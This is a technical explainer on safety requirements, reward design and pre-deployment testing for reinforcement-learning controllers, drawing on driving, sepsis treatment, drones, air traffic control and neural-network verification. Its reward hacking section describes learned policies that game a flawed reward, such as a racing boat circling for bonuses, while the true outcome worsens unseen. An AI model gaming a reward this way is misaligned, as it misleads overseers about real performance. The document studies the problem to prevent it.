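A reward's weights set how much harm a given gain in performance can outweigh, so they are in effect a safety requirement. Suppose a learned driver earns +1 for every kilometre and −100 for every collision. If it averages $D$ km between collisions, it earns $D - 100$ over that distance, while a parked car earns 0. Driving scores better than parking whenever $D$ is more than 100 km, but few people would be willing to ride in a car that crashed every 101 km.

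The same weights also determine which driving style earns more reward. A car that covers 200 km a day and crashes every 150 km earns 200 − 133 = 67 points a day. A cautious car that covers 50 km a day and never crashes earns 50, so training favours the car that crashes.

People do far better than one collision per 100 km. Estimates in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) imply that American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel roughly 75,000 km per police-reported collision, or roughly 2,000 km when drunk. This age group has the most crashes per kilometre. For a reward to break even at the sober teenagers' collision rate, the penalty would have to be about 75,000 points instead of 100.

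*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) treats the choice of penalty as part of the safety argument. An overly protective penalty could remove the benefit of using RL, and one that is too lenient could greatly increase the risk. Knox and colleagues suggest making the choice less arbitrary by expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, one death would cancel out the value of 11.6 million km. Reviewers could at least debate those figures, though a frightened passenger or a broken traffic law is harder to price.

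### Published rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for autonomous driving and examined 10 of them in detail. They developed eight checks that need little or no training. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What a reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives instead of for what it achieves |
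| Preference order | Two runs that people and the reward rank differently |
| Risk tolerance | A break-even accident rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour after training that earns extra points |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters to people but earns or costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one algorithm happened to behave well |
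| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or ending condition |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score. One of these, as they reconstruct it, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The crash also ends the run, so the policy loses the points for the rest of the route and has some incentive to avoid crashing. But on a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway still scores about 500 points, while a parked car scores 0.

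The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and parking score the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a run. One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection, a trip of about 20 metres. It gave +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing is worth 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the time limit −1, so $p$ = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 = 0.835. That is about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward broke even at one collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate of the drunk teenager.

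None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as a drunk 16-year-old's. One was for a racing video game, where road standards do not apply, and crashes in a simulator hurt nobody. The designers could also argue that a realistic penalty would stall training, because a policy that cannot yet drive safely would correctly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its real value as the driving improves. Either approach ends with a reward that an assessor could accept.

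Thirteen of the 19 papers also used *reward shaping*, which adds points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the centre of the lane. These hints can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. There is a safe way to give hints, which is to add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

at each step, where $\Phi$ is any score that designers assign to states, $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Over a long run each state's score is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except the score of the starting state. Runs that start in the same place keep their order. Among the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the real goal.

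All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by hand until the trained car behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the designers' algorithm and training time, and could produce quite different behavior when another team trains on it for longer.

### Reward hacking

A well-known example of *reward hacking*, or scoring well through unwanted behaviour, is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{written}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the written reward, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its expected return under a reward that captures everything people want. The written reward is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

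$$J_{\text{written}}(\pi) < J_{\text{written}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the written score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, so the reward is hackable. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot can't score higher by doing work the owner values less, as long as it either always cleans a given room or never does.

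The simplified reward becomes hackable once policies can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, at random on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The written reward gives them 0.5 and 0, while the owner would give them 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If policies may choose their actions at random, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The argument is short if a run may also start with a lottery, meaning a random choice between policies. If the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst one. Under each reward, any other policy is then worth as much as some lottery between those two. If that lottery had a 60% chance of the best policy under the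 true reward but a 40% chance under the written one, the policy would rank above a 50% lottery under the true reward and below it under the written one, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rankings are identical.

So a designer who simplifies a reward by leaving out noise or pump wear cannot claim that more training will never make things worse. The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies that score nearly as high as possible. Useful simplifications exist when the controller must choose from a finite list of policies, but a neural network with continuously varying weights is not limited to such a list.

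A hackable reward may never lead to hacking, and the definition also counts policies that no training run would find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. They also cite experiments in which other researchers trained on deliberately flawed rewards and saw hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some cases the written and true scores rose together at first, then the true score suddenly collapsed while the written one kept climbing, so an engineer who monitored only the written reward would have seen steady progress.

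### Wrong reward or poor training?

A controller may behave badly because the reward is wrong or because the policy failed to learn what the reward encourages. Engineers can tell which by comparing the reward for the bad run with the reward for the same run after the smallest change that would have made it acceptable.

Suppose a pump controller fills a tank with cheap electricity at night until it overflows. It loses 10 points for the electricity and 5 for the overflow, scoring −15. Stopping in time would have scored −17, because the company would have had to buy more expensive electricity in the morning. The reward is therefore wrong, and more training would make the controller overflow the tank more consistently. If the overflow penalty were 50, overflowing would score −60 and stopping would score higher. If the controller still let the tank overflow, the engineers should look for the fault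 in the training. The simulator may, for example, have rarely produced such a night.

The discount factor can cause the same error as a wrong weight, because it shrinks penalties that arrive late. Engineers therefore need to check the reward and the discount factor together.

### Limits instead of penalties

Designers can also keep safety violations out of the reward and give them a limit of their own. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process:

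$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total of a separate cost, such as the number of overflows per run, and $d$ is the most that people will accept. A common way to solve this is to turn it into a *Lagrangian*, which attaches an adjustable price $\lambda$ to the cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl[J_C(\pi) - d\bigr]$$

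Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_C(\pi) - d]\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. If the limit is 0.01 overflows per run, the policy causes 0.05 and $\eta$ is 100, the price rises by 4 points per overflow. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and falls again if the policy is more cautious than necessary.

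The finished policy still gives harm some weight against performance, but people state how much harm they accept and the algorithm works out the penalty. For the car, engineers would enter a limit of one collision per 75,000 km, which a regulator can discuss, instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a collision.

Imrie and colleagues recommend identifying early which safety requirements conflict with the controller's main goal, because the controller may learn to violate them in pursuit of that goal. Their delivery vehicle could often arrive sooner by crossing zones that damage its cargo or by passing close to an obstacle, so they flag the requirements to avoid both for the RL engineers. They don't need to flag the requirement to arrive before the energy runs out, because pursuing the main goal also helps meet it.

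A constraint on the expected cost limits only the average. The delivery vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in damaging zones, but a policy that spends none in nine runs and 200 in the tenth also averages 20. Designers can correct this by setting the cost to 1 for any run that exceeds 20 steps and 0 for any other run, and setting $d$ to the acceptable share of runs over the limit. The policy may still break the limit during training, and a penalty weight learned in a simulator may be too low for the real plant. A constraint also doesn't help with a harm that nobody listed. Engineers still need a run-time monitor for limits that must hold every time.

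### Comparing rankings

People find it hard to say how many points a collision should cost, but they can usually say which of two runs they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this to test a reward. An expert ranks a set of runs, the reward and discount factor rank the same runs by their returns, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

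$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the expert ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the driving example, a safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this risky trip above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so $\sigma$ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

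Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers. They asked 11 people with RL experience to choose the better of two rewards for an agent that must find food and water on a four-by-four grid. When participants saw only the reward formulas, they chose the one that produced better policies 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. With the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

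This is a large improvement for such a simple tool, but the grid is tiny and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure instead of a person. Real experts may be inconsistent or disagree with each other. For example, a water company's accountant and the local fire chief could rank the same week of pumping quite differently. Bragg and Habli ask whose values the system should follow in such cases. The coefficient cannot provide an answer to that question, and Muslimani and colleagues leave settings with several experts to future work.

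A reward can also score highly while getting the most important pair wrong. The study used 12 runs, which make 66 pairs. A reward that ranked 65 pairs correctly but placed a crash above staying parked would score (65 − 1) ÷ 66 = 0.97. For safety-critical equipment, engineers should list the pairs that the reward must never reverse and check each one separately. They also have to supply dangerous runs, because ordinary runs will not show how the reward ranks a disaster.

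### Learning the reward from comparisons

The same kind of judgement can produce a reward as well as test one. People watch pairs of runs and choose the better one, and a program fits a reward that would explain their choices. A common assumption is that the probability of preferring run A to run B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}}$$

where $G$ is the return under the learned reward. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people choose A 88% of the time. The program adjusts the reward until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

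*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the coefficient from tuning rewards by hand to learning them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to grade five learning methods on three simulated robots whose true reward the researchers knew. The scores ranged from −0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.88. The paper's own method, R4, came first on two of the robots, with 0.72 and 0.63. If there are no ties, a score of 0.72 means that the learned reward puts about 86% of pairs in the right order. No method was reliable on all three robots. The one that scored 0.88 on a running robot scored 0.35 on a humanoid that had to stand.

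A real plant has no true reward to compare with, so engineers would not know which of these scores they had achieved. Knox and colleagues consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable for driving, and suggest applying their checks to learned rewards as well. Rare accidents are a particular difficulty. Someone who watches a thousand clips of 1 km each will probably see no crash from a car that crashes every 75,000 km, and may well see none from one that crashes every 2,000 km, in which case the two cars would look equally good.

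Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deploying it.

### A case from intensive care

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows how a safety analysis can change what a policy learns. The RL policy in the study recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. A doctor writes down a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then decides.

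The original training gave 15 points if a patient survived for 90 days and took away 15 if the patient died. Smaller rewards along the way depended on organ failure and blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation. These are sensible goals, and a reviewer who saw only the list of rewards might well have approved it.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then went through the treatment process, asking at each step what would happen if an action were missing, unnecessary, late or incorrect. One of the six hazards they found for vasopressors was a sudden change between two consecutive doses. The concentration of a common vasopressor in the body halves within seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The original reward had no term for changes in dose.

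The team listed 19 possible causes of this hazard, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation too readily. Five were in the design of the policy: its inputs, reward, cost function, training settings and data. The team wrote a requirement for each, and one overall requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose be "close to clinician practice".

They then counted the patients whose dose jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step, which is roughly the difference between no drug and the highest dose level. After the original policy failed this test, they changed the learning objective to penalise such jumps and retrained the policy.

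| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large jump, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

The analysis found a serious fault that the survival reward had hidden, and the new objective removed more than three-quarters of the dangerous jumps. But the modified policy still made them for nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did. Whether that counts as "close" is debatable, since the requirement gives no number. A hard limit would remove the remaining jumps, but clinicians also made 60 and may have had good reasons for some. Because the comparison used old patient records, it shows what the policy would have recommended, not whether patients would have done better.

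Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried a similar repair on another sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, but changed the reward. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and subtracted 30 points from the reward for each. In 984,269 recorded situations, clinicians had made 21,489 of these decisions. The original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929.

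That is a reduction of only about 6% from the original policy. The team set the penalty at 30 by trial and error, because that was enough to change the policy's behaviour, not because it represented the harm to a patient. They also warn that clinicians probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions deliberately. For example, some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and a penalty that ignores this could teach the policy to withhold the right treatment.

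## How are the requirements tested before deployment?

Engineers test a learned controller mostly in simulation, first under ordinary conditions and then under conditions chosen to make it fail. They can add mathematical proofs, reviews by human experts and a trial run on live data. These methods are good at finding bad controllers but much weaker at showing that a controller fails rarely enough for the most dangerous equipment.

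### A delivery vehicle in six stages

Imrie and colleagues propose AMLAS-RL, a six-stage process that adapts an existing method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Each stage contributes part of the argument for a safety case, and engineers return to an earlier stage after a failure. Their example is the simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in zones that could damage its cargo.

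1. Engineers set the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 steps in damaging zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
2. They translate these into requirements for the policy. This policy controls both wheels directly, so the requirements carry over unchanged.
3. They plan the training and the tests. An independent team writes a separate verification plan, which the developers may not see.
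4. The developers write the reward, train the policy and run their own tests.
5. The independent team carries out its verification plan.
6. Engineers install the policy in the complete system and try it in realistic scenarios, recording the sequence of steps that leads to each error.

Keeping the verification plan from the developers prevents them from tuning the policy until it passes those particular tests. The independent team ran 500 trials with everything placed at random, then 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

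| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in damaging zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers' own trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent trials, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent trials, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy passed with random starts but did not meet two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. It therefore failed verification, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the training and test plans.

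To calculate the last row, the team reduced each situation to four quantities: the status of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the damaging zones. They used 5,000 more trials to estimate how often each simplified situation led to each of the others. Software then calculated the probability of eventually reaching the goal, the probability of ever colliding, and the expected number of steps in damaging zones. The calculation is exact, but its inputs come from the same simulator, so its agreement with the trials is little evidence of how a real vehicle would behave.

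### How much the percentages prove

A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials could easily come from a policy whose true rate is below 60%. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.608 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.608 \times 0.392}{500}} = 0.608 \pm 0.043$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of trials. The true rate is plausibly anywhere from 56.5% to 65.1%, so even the pass with random starts is not established. If the true rate were 60.8%, the team would need about 14,300 trials for the lower end of the interval to reach 60%. That many trials would be cheap in a simulator and out of the question with a real vehicle.

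The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because with 250 trials the interval around 57.6% runs from 51.5% to 63.7%. But the developers have to show that the policy meets its requirements, so uncertainty counts against the policy in both cases. The collision result with random starts is much more certain, since its interval of 3.4% to 7.4% is entirely below the 10% limit.

The figures for damaging zones are averages, but the requirement limits the steps in each mission. The team should have reported the share of missions that broke the limit.

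The formulas and numbers also need checking. Imrie and colleagues define the reward as a score for progress minus a cost, and give the cost of a collision as −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula as printed rewards collisions. This is evidently a slip in the paper, because collisions rose much more slowly than successes during training. The printed formulas for model checking swap the labels for goal and collision, so they literally require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The developers' exact collision rate of 7.56% cannot come from the planned 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions.

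These slips may not have affected the experiment, but the same mistake in the training code would produce a dangerous policy. Someone who did not write the code should calculate the reward for one collision and one successful trip by hand, then compare the results with the code's output.

### Looking for conditions that cause failure

Random trials mostly sample ordinary conditions, so engineers also need a systematic way to find dangerous ones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Hobbs and colleagues applied to the "Have Leash" flight test, treats an accident as a failure of control, even if no component has broken. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask whether each control action would be dangerous if it were missing, unnecessary or badly timed, or if it lasted too long or ended too soon.

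A neural network has no separate modules for navigating and avoiding obstacles that analysts could map. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission instead of the controller. They trained one policy to fly a simulated delivery drone through a forest and split the flight into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Engineers can then test each part separately while disturbing the sensors, the motors or the weather. The proposed disturbances include blocking half the field of view and delaying the motors' response by up to five steps.

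The published results cover obstacle avoidance in different winds, with 20 flights at each level:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air with three trees instead of one, 90% of flights succeeded. The analysts blamed the failures on avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak. At 9 m/s, they mainly blamed manoeuvres that were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

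The evidence is too weak to support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. One of the 20 flights at 4.5 m/s failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of only 75%. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, although every flight counted as a success.

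The team had already presented a broader qualification process in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, September 2025). Its seven steps are requirements, algorithm and simulator, reward and safety limits, training, evaluation, comparison of candidates, and use. Engineers repeat the process for every algorithm they consider, and experience in service leads to new requirements.

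Success rose from 55% to 95% when the training included wind. If each figure comes from 20 flights, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the slides don't give the number of flights for the second figure. The later paper also describes the wind in the 55% case as medium, not "heavy" as in the slides, and contradicts their record that the drone kept its distance in still air. A qualification authority would have to ask for the flight data.

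The improvement was also in handling a disturbance that the policy had now trained on. A harder test would use one absent from its training, such as sudden gusts. Engineers would also have to repeat the tests in still air, among three trees and on landing, because retraining can change previously acceptable behaviour.

### An examination designed for people

Some jobs already have an examination for humans that can be adapted to test AI agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the one that NATS, which manages Britain's en-route air traffic, uses for new air traffic controllers. The adapted version, called Machine Basic Training, comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

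Human trainees take a five-month course with about 30 practice exercises in fictional airspace. Developers can run the same exercises as often as they like, but the final assessment exercises stay hidden. In the final assessment, a program controls simulated traffic in three half-hour runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades the program's safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale and gives reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

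Carvell and colleagues tested two programs, neither trained by RL. Hawk follows rules that the developers drew from interviews with human controllers and from training materials, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths.

| Program and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
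| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The safety grades show that an expert can catch problems an automatic score would miss. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the legal minimum, so it would have received full marks on an automatic count of violations. The assessor failed it because it had not *ensured* separation. Human controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, for example because the radio fails. In several cases, Falcon's aircraft stayed apart only because nothing unexpected happened. An RL reward that penalises only actual violations could easily produce a policy with the same flaw.

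Expert grading is only useful if the experts agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by programs. Their agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. This is well above chance, but instructors could still disagree about a borderline candidate. They were as consistent when grading programs as when grading people.

The exercises also have to run realistically. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulator, which combines historical and live NATS data with a model of how aircraft perform. When Carvell and colleagues replayed trainees' instructions in it, at least 92% of the aircraft in each exercise stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their paths in the college's own simulator. The researchers checked the rest by hand.

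No published work reports a real RL controller passing these tests. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents a teaching scenario in which a controller passes and goes on to an operational trial.

A pass would also mean less for a neural network than for a person. Examiners can infer a lot from a 90-minute examination because they know how human trainees tend to fail. A network might handle all three exercises well and then give an absurd instruction when one aircraft's altitude is missing from the data. The examination therefore complements tests with injected faults but cannot replace them.

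### Proving what a network will do

Trials check individual inputs, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a range. Suppose a very small network sets a pump's speed, in percent, from the water level $x$ in metres:

$$\text{speed} = 80 - 50\max(0,\,x-3) + 10\max(0,\,x-3.4)$$

The two $\max$ terms are ReLU neurons, the most common kind, which output zero unless their input is positive. Engineers want to prove that the speed stays below 55% whenever the level is between 3.6 and 4 metres.

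In that range, the first neuron's output is at least 0.6 and the second's is at most 0.6, so the speed cannot exceed 80 − 50 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.6 = 56%. This bound is slightly too high to meet the requirement, but it overestimates the maximum speed because it combines the first neuron's output at 3.6 metres with the second's at 4 metres. The software therefore splits the range at 3.8 metres and calculates a bound for each half. The bounds are now 54% for the lower half and 46% for the upper half, which proves that the requirement holds at every level in the range, including untested ones.

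The standard test case for this technique is ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. An early prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each to compress a large table of advice. The networks did not learn by RL, but many RL policies have a similar size and structure. Each network's neurons can be on or off in up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, far too many to check one by one. Safety Nets check such networks only at the entries in the table, while formal verification also covers the points in between.

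*Reluplex* (2017) checked ten properties of these networks, including that they never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. One property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the software timed out on the other four. A failed proof can also mean that the requirement is wrong. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later accepted the behaviour because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice, apparently by design.

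Neural-network verification tools have improved considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47. Two tools also solved all 80 problems about the stability of a neural controller for a simplified drone, proving 68 properties and refuting 12.

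Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On a set of deliberately hard image-recognition problems, the best tool solved 38 of 60. The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the overall winner, which did so once. Engineers who rely on a proof for a safety case should therefore confirm it with a second tool.

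Rounding can also undermine a correct proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) note that verification tools usually analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and its results depend on the order of the calculations. They built networks that detected such differences and changed their behaviour, and every tool they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but the finding is another reason to verify the converted network on its intended computer, with some margin.

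A more fundamental limit is that these properties concern one output at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether following the networks' advice second after second prevents collisions. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. If a chain of these situations reached back to a point where the aircraft were too far apart for the system to be active, the system had allowed a collision it should have prevented.

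They found such chains and confirmed that the original, unrounded networks also led to collisions, even under the assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. They could prove the rounded system safe when they set tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The finding concerns an early prototype, but it applies to any controller that acts repeatedly, because a network can satisfy every property required of its individual outputs and still cause an accident.

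### Testing the override

A controller can pass all these tests while its stop button does nothing. Bragg and Habli make the safe transition to a fail-safe state and the safety of that state separate claims in their argument, and each claim needs its own evidence. Engineers can get some of it by causing faults on purpose. For a tank with a learned pump controller, a monitor and a backup, the tests might include:

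| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| The level reading freezes | The monitor rejects the old reading and the backup takes over |
| The policy demands full speed permanently | The monitor slows the pump before the water reaches 3.8 m |
| The monitor's computer stops | The missing signal triggers the backup |
| The policy's computer hangs, then someone presses stop | The pump still reaches its safe state |
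| The pump responds five seconds late | The water still stays below 4 m |

Engineers should repeat these tests at different water levels and pump speeds, because a backup that works when the tank is half full may act too late when it is nearly full. They should also test faults in combination, since a frozen reading and a slow pump may together cause an overflow even if each is harmless alone.

Tests of human override must surprise the operator, because an operator who knows when a fault is due will be watching for it. Testers could freeze a reading on a training simulator at an unannounced point in a long, quiet shift, then measure how long each operator takes to notice, decide and act. In the earlier tank example, the operator had 150 seconds after the alarm to decide. The slowest responses matter more than the average. Some trials should include a false alarm, to see whether operators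 also interrupt a controller that is working well.

Testing whether operators take over in time also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that they do so on at least 95% of occasions, testers need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they need 299. Testers need many operators for these trials, because people who have had several surprise tests in a month start to expect the next one.

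### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the controller runs on live data but is disconnected from the equipment. This exposes it to conditions that simulators tend to leave out. In the air traffic teaching scenario, the policy learned from clean and complete data, while real radar and flight-plan feeds can be late, noisy or missing. Engineers can count how often the inputs leave the operational design domain and how often the monitor would have intervened, and check whether the controller always responds in time.

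Engineers can also compare the controller's proposals with what the operators did. They can then examine the moments where the two differ, though a difference alone does not show who was right.

Shadow mode cannot show the effects of the controller's own actions. Suppose a learned controller adjusts a pump every three minutes, and each action would raise the water in a tank by 1 centimetre too much. In shadow mode, the existing controller keeps the tank at its normal level, so every proposal looks nearly right. If the learned controller ran the pump, its errors would add up to 4.8 metres over the 480 actions in a day, enough to overflow a 4-metre tank.

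To catch this, engineers can take situations from the live data and run the policy from each one in a simulator for several hours. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, but each run starts from conditions that really occurred. Engineers still have to connect the controller to the equipment eventually, preferably with narrow limits on what it can change.

### Why trials alone are not enough

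For failures that could kill many people, aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one per billion flight hours. Suppose a controller has a constant probability $p$ of failing in any hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than $p$, engineers need a test long enough that a controller with that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

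$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the *rule of three*: after $n$ hours without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in $n$.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 machines running constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 4 months |
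| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | About 34 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required total, and retraining restarts the count. The same rule applies to simulated encounters. *Reluplex* mentions that earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million of them. Even if none had revealed a fault, the failure rate could still have been 2 per million encounters like those in the test.

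Simulation could supply the 3 billion hours in less than two weeks if 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran 1,000 times faster than real time. But this would only measure how often the controller fails in the simulator. A real hazard that the simulator omits would never appear, however long it ran. The factory heating controller, for example, did much worse in operation than its simulator had predicted.

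Formal methods are not a complete solution either. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) note in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the enormous number of possible states makes both exhaustive checking and reliability estimates difficult for learned systems.

Engineers can reduce the testing needed by splitting the safety claim between the policy and the monitor. They might show that the policy needs the monitor to intervene at most once per 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 hours of testing in which no intervention is needed. They might then show that the monitor misses at most 1 dangerous situation in 10,000, which takes 30,000 successful tests. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one failure per billion hours. Both tests are feasible, at least for equipment that exists in large numbers. But the multiplication is valid only if the policy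 and the monitor fail independently, and they don't if they share a sensor.

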